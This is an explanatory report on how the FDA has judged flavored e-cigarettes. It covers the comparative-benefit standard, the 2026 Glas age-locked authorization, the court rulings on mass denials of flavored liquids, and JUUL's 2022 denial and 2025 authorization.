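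However, a fair comparison has to treat both sides alike. Some of the 40,000 young users might have vaped something else, such as an illegal disposable, if the mango product had not been available. If that were true of more than 30,000 of them, the added harm would fall below 5,000 life-years and the product would pass again, but an applicant would struggle to prove that so many would have vaped anyway.

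### From Vuse Solo to menthol

An application for a tobacco-flavored e-cigarette does not have to make the comparison. Young people use these products less, every smoker who switches counts toward the benefit, and the company may rely on weaker or more general evidence of that benefit. The FDA authorized its first e-cigarette, Vuse Solo, on such an application in October 2021. The order covered the device and its tobacco-flavored cartridges. On the same day, the FDA refused ten flavored products that R.J. Reynolds had submitted under the same brand.

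Menthol e-cigarettes were harder to judge because smokers of menthol cigarettes tend to prefer them, but some teenagers like them too. Filter's *Memos Show FDA Overruled Science-Office Call to OK Menthol Vapes* describes two internal memos on the question. The FDA's Office of Science had recommended authorizing menthol e-cigarettes for the first time, and the office of Brian King, then director of the Center for Tobacco Products, objected. A later Filter article explained that the dispute dated from 2022 and concerned products made by a company called Logic.

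Filter took the memos as a sign that the agency opposed every flavor except tobacco. By the FDA's narrower account, it decided in 2022, while reviewing a menthol application, that menthol products need the same kind of comparative studies as other flavors. Later events fit the FDA's account better, because NJOY met that requirement and the agency authorized menthol versions of its Ace and Daily devices on June 21, 2024. Perrone (2026) reports in *Why is the FDA approving kid-friendly, fruit-flavored e-cigarettes?* that adults who used NJOY's menthol products were significantly more likely to quit or cut down on cigarettes than those who used tobacco flavors. Juul later showed the same for its menthol products.

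### The March 2026 draft guidance

By then companies knew that a flavor had to provide some added benefit, but not how much. The FDA addressed this question in its draft guidance, released on March 9, 2026, and acknowledged there that it had not previously distinguished explicitly between flavors by their risk to young people.

The FDA has now proposed a sliding scale for the evidence that different flavors need. Fruit, candy and dessert flavors face a high burden of proof. Menthol may pass with a "relatively small" added benefit, and so may coffee, tea or spice flavors if the evidence shows that they appeal little to young people. The FDA noted that menthol's share among young vapers fell from 26.6% in 2022 to 15.1% in 2024. A company can try to show that its own flavor has little youth appeal, for example by having panels of adults aged 18 to 21 stand in for teenagers and judge flavors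 without vaping them. Low use in a national survey is not sufficient proof, because students may rarely use a flavor simply because few shops carry it.

The draft also covers device access restrictions, which are locks that keep an e-cigarette from working until the user proves their age. The FDA had little experience of how these locks perform in everyday use, and it wrote that a company relying on a lock alone to protect young people from a fruit flavor would carry "an especially high burden".

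Lawyers at Tobacco Law Blog (2026) wrote that the draft showed the FDA "doubling down on its heightened expectations" for flavored products. Eight weeks later, the agency authorized mango- and blueberry-flavored products.

### The Glas authorization

Glas, a small company in Los Angeles, applied for FDA authorization in 2021. On May 5, 2026, the agency authorized four of the company's pods, which are sealed cartridges of liquid. Two were menthol. The other two, mango and blueberry, were the first e-cigarettes authorized in a flavor other than tobacco or menthol.

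To use the device, a buyer downloads a phone app and proves with a government ID that they are at least 21. The device then works only within about ten meters of that phone, and it locks if it loses contact with the phone for an hour. The app also runs random biometric checks to confirm that the registered user is the one vaping. Bret Koplow of the Center for Tobacco Products called such locks "a potential game changer" in the FDA (2026) announcement.

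Glas had also run a trial, which National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes Glas Flavored ENDS Products, Opening an Age-Gating Pathway for Flavors* (2026) describes. The company randomly divided 400 adults, who all smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no plans to quit, into four groups. Three groups received Glas pods in tobacco, menthol or fruit flavors. The fourth received the tobacco-flavored NJOY Ace, which was already authorized. After three months, 21% of the tobacco group and 21% of the menthol group had stopped smoking, compared with 13% of the fruit group and 11% of the NJOY group. In each of the three Glas groups, 45% to 46% had cut their smoking by at least half.

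The fruit flavors did not help more smokers quit than the tobacco flavor did. They may have helped fewer, but the trial was too small to establish this. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 100 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of eight percentage points between groups that small. A trial would need roughly 340 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

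Matthew Farrelly, who directs the center's Office of Science, gave the FDA's reasons in a memo, *Director's Summary of Glas G2 Electronic Cigarette Products* (2026). He accepted that the data showed no significant advantage for fruit or menthol over tobacco flavor, but he thought the company did not need one because the lock protected young people well enough. A flavored product could therefore qualify either by showing an added benefit or by having stringent safeguards against youth use.

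In the mango example, suppose that a lock keeps out all but 2,000 of the 40,000 young users, cutting the harm to 1,000 life-years. A flavor that leads 1,000 more smokers to switch now passes even on the strict count, but one that leads to no extra switching still fails unless the lock lowers the risk to that of an ordinary tobacco-flavored product, leaving no added harm to offset. Glas showed no extra switching, so the decision is consistent with the FDA's earlier approach only if a locked mango device is about as unattractive or inaccessible to teenagers as an unlocked tobacco one.

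The evidence that the lock keeps young people from using the device is thin. Glas tested it on 43 people under 21, and none of them could activate the device, but with so few people the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. The test also measured only whether young people could get through the age check themselves, not whether they could use a device that a 22-year-old friend had unlocked for them. Most young people who vape get their e-cigarettes from people they know, though the random checks and the link to the phone should make sharing harder. Farrelly acknowledged some remaining risk from the small sample and the controlled setting, and the FDA required Glas to target its advertising at adults and report on how well its safeguards work. The agency can withdraw the order if youth use rises notably.

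The lock can also keep adults from using the e-cigarette. Between 83% and 96% of the 120 adults tested completed the age check, so up to one in six smokers who wanted to switch might give up at this first step.

Parts of the memo are hard to reconcile with other figures:

- Farrelly gave switching rates of 12% to 18% across the five flavors, lower at the top end than the 21% in the published account. He did not state how many smokers took part or how he counted those who dropped out, so a reader cannot tell why the figures differ.
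- He compared those rates with the fewer than 6% of smokers who quit after 6 to 12 months with little or no help. Three months is a much shorter test, and some of the Glas switchers will presumably have gone back to smoking by month six.
- He put the lifetime cancer risk from cigarettes at 10,000 cases per 100,000 users. The percentages in the same memo work only with a figure near 20,000, which is the one the FDA's toxicologists had presented in February.

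The FDA estimates that the new Glas pods carry between 1.4% and 10% of the cancer risk of a cigarette. All of them are above the median for e-cigarettes already authorized, and the highest is more than seven times that median. Smokers who switch to the pods would still greatly reduce their cancer risk, but people who switch from another authorized e-cigarette may increase theirs. Farrelly concluded that the benefit to smokers outweighed this potential harm.

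### Pressure from both directions

In February 2026, the FDA's scientists were ready to authorize several of the flavors. They had judged that children were unlikely to use the products with the age lock in place. A deputy to Commissioner Marty Makary blocked the decision, PBS reported, citing internal memos that the agency later released.

Donald Trump promised in his 2024 campaign to "save" vaping. On the day of the authorization, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had rebuked FDA commissioner Marty Makary the previous weekend for moving too slowly on flavored products (cited in The Straits Times, *FDA authorises first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes in US amid political pressure*, 2026). Makary resigned a week later, and a source told CBS News that the e-cigarette dispute was the reason (*Marty Makary resigns as FDA commissioner after internal tensions*). In a letter released by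 Senator Blumenthal's office, senators accused the FDA of "effectively abandoning its scientific integrity" to help the president.

That charge fits the timing but not the whole sequence of events. If the reports are right, the president pushed the agency toward the decision its reviewers had recommended, after its political leadership had overruled them. Managers had similarly overruled the scientists on menthol in 2022, when they wanted more evidence than the scientists did. Such interventions are easy to defend, whichever way they go, because the standard has no fixed weights and a manager who disagrees with the reviewers can weigh the benefits and risks differently.

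The pressure may have made the FDA explain itself less carefully. Its review of Juul's menthol products ran to more than 90 pages, and the agency had almost always posted such reviews as soon as it announced an authorization. The Glas memo came out on June 8, more than a month late, and left out basic facts about the trial.

### Two complaints about the standard

Manufacturers complain that they cannot plan for a test this vague. Small companies described their difficulties to the FDA at the February roundtable, Tobacco Reporter noted. An applicant can find out what kind of study the agency wants but not what result would be good enough, which makes the study hard to design. If a fruit flavor needs to beat tobacco by eight percentage points, a trial with 340 smokers per group may be enough. If three points would do, at quit rates like those in the Glas trial, the company needs about 2,200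 per group. In its draft guidance, the FDA gives no figure for a "relatively small" benefit or a large one. It also discouraged companies from relying on device locks for fruit flavors, shortly before Glas succeeded with one.

The FDA says that products differ too much for a single threshold and that the statute calls for a judgment on each. It offers to meet companies to discuss their study plans, and it held the roundtable to try to make the process more predictable. This is a good answer on toxicology, since a manufacturer can calculate its own cancer estimate and compare it with the published median before applying. It is much weaker on flavors, where the outcome depends on how many extra smokers who switch make up for one extra young user. The FDA has never published even a rough range for that number.

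Advocates of vaping as a substitute for smoking object that the test gives adult smokers too little weight. *Marty Makary's Irrational Resistance to Flavored Nicotine Vapes Drove His FDA Resignation* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the share of high school students who vape fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 5.2% in 2025. If the risk to young people has fallen this much, the benefit needed to offset it should fall too. The law firm writing in National Law Review made the same argument.

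This is a fair reading of a balancing test, but it takes the decline as given. The crackdown on flavored products is credited with part of the decline, according to CBS News in *Fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults OK'd by FDA in major shift under Trump*. If the crackdown did help, authorizing many more flavored products could reverse some of the decline. In a letter commenting on the draft guidance, posted by the American College of Physicians (2026), health organizations supported the FDA's view that flavored products pose a greater risk to young people than tobacco-flavored ones.

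Many former smokers insist that flavors help adults quit. Glas's chief executive, Sean Greenbaum, said the company's data showed that flavored products "can play an important role" in moving smokers away from cigarettes, according to Scientific American's *Anti-nicotine advocates and lawmakers criticize the FDA's decision to approve flavored vapes*. In the company's trial, 13% of the fruit group quit, which supports a modest version of his claim, but there was no sign that fruit worked better than tobacco flavor. The wider research that the FDA cites is mixed. Smith and colleagues (2025) found that smokers offered other flavors took up vaping more readily and cut down more than those offered only tobacco flavor. Lindson and colleagues (2025) pooled several trials and found no clear link between flavors and quitting.

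Trials like Glas's may also miss part of the benefit. Everyone who enrolled was open to trying an e-cigarette and received one in an assigned range of flavors. In a shop, some smokers who would never have considered a tobacco-flavored device might pick up a mango one, and a trial of this design cannot count them. The FDA has said it is open to evidence that a new flavor brings in such smokers, but it leaves the applicant to find them.

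## Why did the FDA reject flavored e-liquids en masse, and what did the courts say?

In the summer of 2021, ten months after the deadline for applications, the FDA began to demand proof that a flavored e-cigarette helps smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one does. Within weeks it had refused hundreds of thousands of flavored products, many of them bottled liquids from small companies. Those companies have argued ever since that the agency set this requirement after they had applied. The Supreme Court rejected one version of that argument in 2025, and a federal appeals court accepted another in August 2026.

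### What applicants knew in 2020

Before the September 2020 deadline, the FDA used three main documents, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, to tell manufacturers what it expected. In June 2019 it issued guidance on what an application should contain. In September 2019 it proposed a regulation on the same subject, including marketing plans and steps to keep products from young people. In April 2020 it published the enforcement priorities that singled out flavored cartridges. The agency finalized the regulation after the deadline. A federal appeals court has since upheld it against a challenge by small manufacturers, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA’s Vape Rule*.

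The FDA generally did not name the studies an application had to include. It said it did not expect long-term studies and would look for "valid scientific evidence", including evidence on how a product's health risks compared with those of similar products. A company could provide that comparison largely through laboratory tests of its aerosol. But it would have to follow smokers over time, which is much more work, to find out whether its mango liquid gets more smokers off cigarettes than its tobacco-flavored liquid does.

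### The "fatal flaw" memo

FDA staff looked for a quick way to sort applications for more than six million products. In an internal memo of July 9, 2021, they wrote that an application for a flavored product would "likely receive a marketing denial order" if it contained neither a randomized controlled trial, which assigns smokers to different products by chance, nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. The document became known as the "fatal flaw" memo because this gap could lead to denial regardless of what else the application contained. Reviewers then used a form with checkboxes for the two kinds of study.

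In August the FDA replaced the memo with one that let reviewers accept other kinds of studies, as long as the studies reliably measured how smokers' behavior changed over time and still compared users of flavored products with users of tobacco-flavored ones. The agency later rescinded the August memo too.

The FDA announced its first denials on August 26, 2021, for about 55,000 flavored products from three companies. By September 9, a year after the application deadline, it had denied more than 946,000.

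One of the denials that followed, dated October 14, went to Drip More, which sells fruit- and candy-flavored liquids under the name Candy King and had applied for 64 products on the last possible day. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that denial in *Drip More LLC v. FDA* (Huie, 2026), quoting the order at length. The FDA told Drip More that it needed robust evidence of the benefit to adult smokers. This could have come from a trial, a cohort study or another reliable comparison of flavored and tobacco-flavored products over time. Drip More had submitted a one-time consumer survey, which the agency rejected because it did not test the products in the application, follow anyone's smoking or separate the results by flavor. The FDA did not assess the rest of the application because this key evidence was missing.

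The FDA said it had also skipped the marketing plans "for the sake of efficiency". It reasoned that no plan it had seen so far would reduce a flavored product's appeal to young people enough to matter, and that it knew of no sales restriction that had worked. A plan therefore could not make up for a missing comparison.

### General evidence of harm, specific evidence of benefit

The FDA relied on national data about flavored products as a class to show the risk to young people. In 2020, 84.7% of high school students who vaped used a flavored product. In earlier data, 93.2% of young users had started with one, compared with 52.9% of users aged 25 and over. But the FDA required each applicant to show the benefit to smokers with evidence about its own products.

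Drip More tried to answer the first part with records of about 650 online purchases in 2018, which showed a median customer age of 34, and four years of national surveys in which no underage respondent had reported using its brand. Huie found neither persuasive. He reasoned that a shop's records will not show sales it knows to be illegal, that many teenagers get e-cigarettes from friends, and that few survey respondents will write in the name of a small brand. He added that the company had never explained why a liquid called Berry Dweebz would appeal to adults but not to young people.

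This is convincing about Drip More, but it also shows how hard it was for a small company to escape the presumption, since low use in a survey may only mean that few people have heard of the brand. The difference in treatment has a basis in the statute, which puts the burden of proof on the applicant. This meant that the FDA, which had a million products to refuse, could write the case against them once and reuse it.

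### Triton and Vapetasia

The case that reached the Supreme Court came from two makers of liquids for refillable devices, Wages and White Lion Investments (which does business as Triton Distribution) and Vapetasia. Their products included "Iced Pineapple Express" and "Suicide Bunny Mother's Milk and Cookies". The FDA denied their applications in September 2021 because it saw no strong evidence that the flavors added a benefit over tobacco flavor, and it did not evaluate the companies' marketing plans.

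Both companies went to the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The appendix that the Department of Justice (2024) filed with the Supreme Court records the steps there:

- On October 26, 2021, the court granted Triton a stay, which suspended the denial while the case went on.
- On July 18, 2022, a panel of three judges ruled for the FDA.
- On January 3, 2024, the full court, sitting en banc, reversed that result and ruled for the companies.

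The full court held that the FDA had reversed its positions without warning applicants or justifying the changes. According to the court, the agency had said that it did not expect long-term studies, then denied the applications because they lacked a trial or cohort study. It had required a comparison between flavors that it had not asked for. Its enforcement policy had concentrated on cartridges, but it then treated bottled liquids just as severely. It had also stressed the importance of marketing plans, then ignored them. The court therefore found the denials "arbitrary and capricious", the Administrative Procedure Act's phrase for decisions that an agency has not reasonably explained.

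Most other appeals courts that had heard similar cases had sided with the FDA, including the Fourth Circuit in *Avail Vapor, LLC v. FDA* (2022).

### The Supreme Court's decision of April 2, 2025

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. It analyzed the case under the change-in-position doctrine. A court applying this doctrine first asks whether the agency changed course and, if it did, whether it gave satisfactory reasons for the change.

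Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the opinion, went through the FDA's guidance closely and found no improper change on three of the four points.

| Subject | What the FDA had told applicants | What it did in 2021 | The Supreme Court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of study | It did not expect long-term studies but wanted valid scientific evidence | Refused applications with no trial, cohort study or comparably strong evidence | Consistent, because the FDA had always asked for rigorous evidence |
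| Comparison between flavors | Compare the product's health risks with those of similar products | Required proof of more benefit than a tobacco-flavored product gives | Consistent with the statute and with the FDA's stated worry about sweet flavors |
| Type of device | Flavored cartridges were an enforcement priority | Refused flavored liquids for refillable devices too | The FDA had never promised such liquids a safe harbor |
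| Marketing plans | Plans to limit youth access were important | Left them unread | No ruling on the error, which the FDA did not contest; sent back to decide whether it mattered |

In ruling on the comparison, the Court relied heavily on the wording of the public health standard, which Alito called "an inherently comparative judgment". He accepted that the FDA had not spelled out the comparison in advance, but reasoned that the agency had no duty to publish any guidance and could work out what the statute meant as it decided applications.

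The "fatal flaw" memo did not change the result. The companies said that reviewers had secretly kept applying it, but the Court found enough in the record to conclude that the FDA had never enforced it rigidly. The August memo's wider test and denial letters that allowed for other evidence helped the agency.

The doctrine protects companies only from an agency that contradicts itself, which has the awkward effect of favoring agencies that say little. Because the FDA kept its advice loose, it was in less legal trouble than if it had published a detailed list of studies in 2019 and later asked for more.

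### Did the unread marketing plans matter?

The Court sent back only the question of whether the FDA's failure to read the plans was a harmless error. Courts do not usually make an agency repeat its work over a mistake that could not have affected the result. The Fifth Circuit had held that an error was harmless only if the law would require the agency to reach the same result anyway. The Supreme Court found this too narrow, because an error can also be harmless when it clearly had no bearing on the procedure the agency used or the substance of its decision. But it warned that when an agency bases a decision on a bad reason, judges should generally send the case back to the agency, even if they suspect it would reach the same result for a different reason.

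Six other appeals courts had already excused the FDA for not reviewing companies' marketing plans. They reasoned that the companies proposed age checks and advertising limits, which the agency had found inadequate in 2020. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in 2022 in a case brought by Bidi Vapor, whose plan included technology to trace products and detect counterfeits.

The FDA's later decisions support the majority view for ordinary marketing plans. When the agency denied the menthol liquids at issue in the Fifth Circuit's *VDX Distro v. FDA* (2026), it did read the marketing plan and still found it insufficient. It said the only adequate safeguards it had seen were locks on the device, such as a fingerprint check. A plan limited to careful advertising would therefore almost certainly have failed in 2021 too. But a plan with a lock might have succeeded, as Glas's did in 2026, and the FDA could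 not know whether a plan included one without reading it.

The agency has since told VDX that it now reviews every proposed restriction because of concerns that some courts had raised. Some applications went back into review so that the agency could consider their marketing plans, according to *New MDO Appeal Challenges Undeclared FDA Flavor Ban*, an article on the vaping trade site Vaping360.

### How a shop in Texas lets a manufacturer choose its court

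Because the appeals courts were divided, manufacturers had good reason to care which one heard their case. The Tobacco Control Act lets "any person adversely affected" by a denial seek review in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where that person lives or has a principal place of business. R.J. Reynolds's vapor company is based in North Carolina, so on its own it could have gone only to the D.C. Circuit or the Fourth Circuit, both of which had already ruled for the FDA in similar cases. When the FDA denied its berry and menthol products, the company instead filed in the Fifth Circuit with retailers, two of which were based there.

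The FDA argued that only the applicant is adversely affected by a denial. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* The majority held that retailers are adversely affected too, because they lose the profit on a product that the FDA refuses and risk punishment if they sell it anyway. It also noted that Congress used narrower words elsewhere in the Act, allowing only the holder of an authorization to challenge its withdrawal.

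Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. She read the Act as setting up a process between the manufacturer and the FDA, with no role for retailers, and objected that the ruling would let manufacturers evade the limits on where they may sue.

The FDA's remaining argument was that even if a retailer may sue, each company in a joint case should have to show that it belongs in that court. The Supreme Court declined to consider this because the agency had raised it too late. The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument in August 2026, holding that one properly located petitioner is enough for all of them. A manufacturer from anywhere in the country can now have its case heard in that circuit by joining with a local shop that would have sold its product.

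### The question that the Supreme Court left open

The companies in *Wages* also suggested that the FDA should have adopted its comparison through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments before issuing a binding rule. The Supreme Court declined to decide this question because it had not agreed to hear it and lacked proper briefing on it.

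Manufacturers then made two versions of this argument. The first relied on the Tobacco Control Act, which requires the FDA to issue a public proposal before adopting a "tobacco product standard". At a Fifth Circuit hearing in April 2026, Judge Andrew Oldham asked why the comparison was not such a standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Presses FDA on Flavored Vape Study Requirements* (2026). In June, a panel of the same court said the FDA's apparently uniform denials seemed to "squawk" like a rule, according to Brewer's *5th Circ. Pushes FDA On Block Of Flavored Vapes* (2026).

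The Fifth Circuit rejected the first version on June 24, 2026, in the VDX case. It looked at the two standards that Congress wrote into the Act itself, a ban on most flavors in cigarettes and a limit on pesticide residue. Both set fixed rules. A company cannot sell a strawberry cigarette however good its evidence, but it can sell a menthol e-cigarette if it proves the added benefit. The judges called the FDA's comparison "a balancing test, not a ban". They left the second version, under the Administrative Procedure Act, for another case.

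### NicQuid v. FDA

That case came eight weeks later, on August 19, 2026, when a different Fifth Circuit panel vacated the denials in seven consolidated cases and sent the applications back to the FDA. The decision, *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026), is usually called *NicQuid v. FDA*, after its lead case. Judge Jerry Smith, who had also sat on the VDX panel, wrote it.

NicQuid, which makes nicotine liquids, sought authorization in 2020 for flavors including Menthol Blend, Spearmint and Strawberry-Peach, and the FDA denied it in May 2024. After the Supreme Court's decision, the company dropped its claims about sweet flavors, leaving only its claims about menthol, tobacco-flavored and zero-nicotine products. The panel accepted that it could no longer call the comparison requirement an arbitrary change of position or a disguised product standard. It ruled only that the requirement was a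 substantive rule that the FDA had adopted without the notice and comment the Administrative Procedure Act requires.

The Supreme Court had considered whether the FDA contradicted its earlier advice, while the NicQuid panel considered whether the agency had to consult the public before binding everyone to a new requirement. An agency can violate a duty to consult the public even if it has never contradicted itself. The panel gave three reasons for treating the required comparison as a rule.

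The FDA's policy applied to thousands of existing applicants and to anyone who might apply later, whereas a decision in an individual case settles the rights of its parties. The companies said the FDA had denied more than 1.2 million flavored products while approving four menthol ones, and the panel thought the facts could not have been materially identical for so many products.

The panel considered the FDA's approach binding because reviewers could not approve a flavored product without the comparison. The judges cited the 2021 memo, two internal memos from October 2022 that extended the approach to menthol, and the March 2026 draft guidance, in which the FDA said it had long applied the approach.

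**Origin.** The panel found that FDA leaders had made the policy in private and only then begun to use it in decisions on applications.

The FDA relied on *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a 1947 Supreme Court decision that generally lets agencies develop standards either by issuing rules or by deciding cases. Smith replied that none of the Court's reasons for allowing this choice applied. The Court had reasoned that an agency may meet a problem it could not foresee, have too little experience to write a rule, or face facts too varied for any rule to cover. By 2026 the FDA had years of experience with such applications and had long known that flavors attract teenagers.

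Smith also argued more broadly that if an agency could make binding policy through denial orders like these, it would have little reason to use more demanding procedures. When an agency makes policy through formal hearings, the parties can present evidence and answer the other side. A marketing denial order involves no such hearing. The companies learned of the comparison when they received their denials and had no chance to comment on it or to add the missing study.

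### Is the comparison really a rule?

Nine days before the NicQuid decision, the Ninth Circuit rejected the same argument in the Drip More case. Keller and Heckman represented the companies in both cases. Huie reasoned that the denial of Drip More's applications was a decision in a case rather than a rule, because it affected only Drip More and took effect at once. A high rate of refusal did not change that. He also cited the Supreme Court's statement that the FDA could work out the comparative standard while evaluating applications.

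The two courts interpreted the refusal figures quite differently. The NicQuid panel calculated that the FDA had approved 0.000333% of flavored products, or 0.000666% with the four Glas products included, and considered this effectively a ban. But counting products is a poor measure, since one small company can account for dozens of them. In the Ninth Circuit, Drip More's own lawyer said that applicants had submitted comparative evidence in ten cases and that the FDA had granted all ten. That number equals the six menthol products authorized before 2026 plus Glas's four, so he was probably counting products too. Almost all applicants failed because they lacked a comparative study. This is equally consistent with a reasonable test that few companies could pass and a test that few companies knew they would have to take.

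In places, the panel overstated the requirement, writing that the FDA automatically denied any flavored application without a randomized trial. The August 2021 memo and the denial letters allowed other kinds of study, and the Supreme Court had found no rigid rule about method. According to the VDX opinion, the FDA traces its approach to menthol back to the Logic applications, which is how policy made through individual cases is supposed to develop.

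The panel's argument about the comparison itself is stronger, because the agency applied that comparison universally. Even the VDX panel, which ruled for the FDA, acknowledged this.

According to FDA Law Blog, the FDA told the Fifth Circuit in a letter of May 14, 2026, that it decides case by case, citing its authorization of Glas's pods without a proven advantage over tobacco flavor. VDX answered that Glas had still met the requirement for a comparative study by submitting one. Both accounts fit the facts. The FDA had accepted Glas's lock in place of a better trial result, but it had not yet approved a non-tobacco flavor without any comparison. The NicQuid panel treated the Glas authorization as an individual decision but did not explain how reviewers with no discretion could have made one.

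On the narrower legal question, the Ninth Circuit's reading seems closer to what the Supreme Court wrote in 2025, though the Fifth Circuit was right that the Supreme Court had left the matter open. Mealey's *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (2026) reported that a second Ninth Circuit panel followed the Drip More decision within weeks. On November 30, Curley (2026) reported that the Fourth Circuit had also rejected an e-liquid company's challenge to the denial of three applications for flavored products, finding that the agency had not violated federal rules in its review. Because the circuits disagree, the same denial may now be lawful or unlawful depending on where a company sues, which gives the Supreme Court a reason to take up the question it left open.

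### What the winners received

The NicQuid decision did not make any product legal to sell, as Keller and Heckman explained in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, a post on the firm's Continuum of Risk blog. The FDA may still weigh the risk to young people and consider comparative evidence. The court told the agency to rethink the requirement, adopt it again after public comment or take other appropriate steps.

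The NicQuid ruling has nonetheless affected companies that were not parties to the case. On November 18, 2026, the FDA rescinded three denial orders covering 248 disposables and 32 liquids made by Charlie's Holdings. The company says the agency cited the ruling as its reason, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Rescinds MDOs for 280 Charlie’s Holdings Products* (2026). The applications return to "filed" status without a new submission, and the products remain unauthorized.

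The May 2026 enforcement policy makes filed status valuable, and Charlie's says 56 of its disposables have been selected for the FDA's proposed public list. An application can also be worth money before the FDA decides on it. Charlie's earlier sold 16 products with applications for $7.5 million in cash, about $470,000 each, and could receive up to $4.2 million more if certain conditions are met.

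### An agency that learns as it reads

It would be unfair to expect the FDA to have known in 2019 exactly what evidence it would want in 2021. It had never reviewed e-cigarettes on this scale, and it presumably learned from the applications how little evidence most companies had. If an agency had to set every evidentiary requirement before accepting its first application, it would either wait years to begin or guess.

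The FDA's use of its new knowledge is harder to defend. The July memo came ten months after the application deadline, and the standard switching trial takes six months. If the agency had told applicants in the fall of 2020 that it wanted a comparison between flavors, at least the better-funded ones could have started a trial. It could also have sent such a letter in August 2021 instead of a denial. That would have created a problem approval systems do not normally face, because many of these products were already in shops and a pause for more research could have kept them there. The court-ordered year of tolerated sales was about to end, and the agency chose to clear its backlog of applications.

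The courts have given applicants few ways to object to this. Applicants cannot rely on the change-in-position doctrine if the agency's advice was vague enough. In the VDX case, the Fifth Circuit also rejected a claim that the public health standard is itself too vague. It reasoned that a law must give fair warning of what it forbids, and that this law clearly forbids selling without an order. The standard only tells the FDA how to decide. On that reasoning, legislators can make a test for approval much less precise than a prohibition would have to be.

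NicQuid offers a partial remedy by letting an agency decide its first cases individually and then requiring it to put what it has learned into a written rule. The panel did not say how many cases are enough, and a written rule also has risks. If the FDA had adopted a rule in 2022 requiring every flavored product to outperform tobacco flavor, it would have impeded Glas's lock unless the agency had included an exception for a technology it had hardly seen in use. Public comments might have suggested one, since manufacturers knew more than the agency about what they were building.

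The companies that won in court have gained little in practice so far. NicQuid applied in 2020, and the FDA denied its applications nearly four years later. In 2026 the court sent them back to the agency, which had still not settled what evidence it would accept for them.

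## Why was JUUL denied in 2022 and authorized in 2025?

JUUL is a small e-cigarette with replaceable pods of nicotine liquid. It went on sale in 2015 and made up 49.7% of US e-cigarette sales in 2021, according to the American Public Health Association's statement *FDA Bans JUUL Products From the U.S. Market*. Health groups blame it more than any other brand for the surge in teenage vaping. In June 2022 the FDA ordered every JUUL product off the US market, but the order was in effect for only a day. Three years later the agency authorized the same products.

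| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 29, 2020 | JUUL Labs applies for its device and four pods (tobacco and menthol, each with 3% or 5% nicotine) |
| March 26, 2021 | The FDA sends a deficiency letter, which lists gaps in the applications; JUUL answers on June 22 |
| June 23, 2022 | The FDA denies all five products |
| June 24, 2022 | A federal appeals court temporarily stays the denial |
| July 5, 2022 | The FDA stays the denial itself and opens an internal review |
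| June 6, 2024 | The FDA rescinds the denial and sends another deficiency letter; JUUL answers on August 30 |
| July 17, 2025 | The FDA authorizes all five products |
| August 28, 2026 | The FDA authorizes JUUL2, a new device with its own tobacco and menthol pods |

The first authorization came almost five years after the application, about ten times the 180 days the statute allows to review a complete application.

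### What the FDA objected to

The FDA denied the products because the applications "lacked sufficient evidence regarding the toxicological profile of the products" (quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update*, 2022). Its two concerns were genotoxicity (damage to DNA, which can lead to cancer) and the leaching of chemicals from the pod into the liquid. The agency said that JUUL's data on both risks were insufficient and conflicting and that it could not complete its assessment, but it did not find that JUUL was unusually dangerous.

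The FDA's stated ground for the 2022 denial was toxicology, although many people welcomed the decision as if it were based on youth use. In *FDA Acts to Protect Kids by Denying Marketing Applications for Juul E-Cigarettes*, Myers (2022), president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, called it the FDA's most significant action against the youth vaping epidemic. But the toxicology objection covered both the tobacco and menthol pods, and it would have applied equally to a brand unknown to teenagers.

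JUUL's chief regulatory officer, Joe Murillo, replied that the company had provided enough high-quality data "to address all issues raised by the agency" (Filter, *Juul Ordered Off the US Vape Market by the FDA*). JUUL then argued that the FDA had overlooked data already in the company's application. JUUL Labs (2025) says it submitted more than 110 studies, but that number does not show whether they included the ones the FDA needed.

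The FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025), which summarizes the agency's reasons for the later authorization, describes conflicting data. In laboratory tests, the liquids in the two 5% pods were genotoxic, and so was the aerosol from the 3% tobacco pod. JUUL's animal tests of the aerosol were negative. The FDA doubted those results because nicotine's toxicity limits the dose an animal can receive, and because the aerosol contains chemicals known to damage DNA, which a high enough dose should have revealed. JUUL had also run the Ames test, which looks for mutations in bacteria, using ethanol as a solvent. Ethanol can disable the enzymes that the test needs to detect some mutagens.

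### How the second review dealt with the toxicology

In June 2024 the FDA's toxicologists set out the method that the agency now uses for e-cigarettes generally, which is to add up the cancer risks of a product's chemicals. JUUL repeated the Ames test and another genotoxicity test with different solvents and got negative results with valid controls. But by then the FDA had concluded that tests on a whole liquid or aerosol generally add little to a cancer assessment, so the new results hardly mattered and the flaws in JUUL's earlier tests "were no longer a toxicology concern". The agency did not decide which of the conflicting tests was right.

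The new method was not simply easier to pass. JUUL's original cancer assessment had counted only a set of recognized harmful chemicals in the aerosol. The FDA now also wanted the ingredients and the leached chemicals in the total, and JUUL gave it a fuller account in August 2024. The agency corrected that account and arrived at these estimates:

| Pod, used with the JUUL device | Extra cancers per 100,000 lifetime users | Share of a reference cigarette's risk | Compared with the median authorized e-cigarette |
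|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 3% nicotine | 411 | 2.1% | 55% higher |
| Tobacco, 5% nicotine | 373 | 1.9% | 41% higher |
| Menthol, 3% nicotine | 159 to 338 | 0.8% to 1.7% | 40% lower to 28% higher |
| Menthol, 5% nicotine | 165 to 368 | 0.8% to 1.8% | 38% lower to 39% higher |

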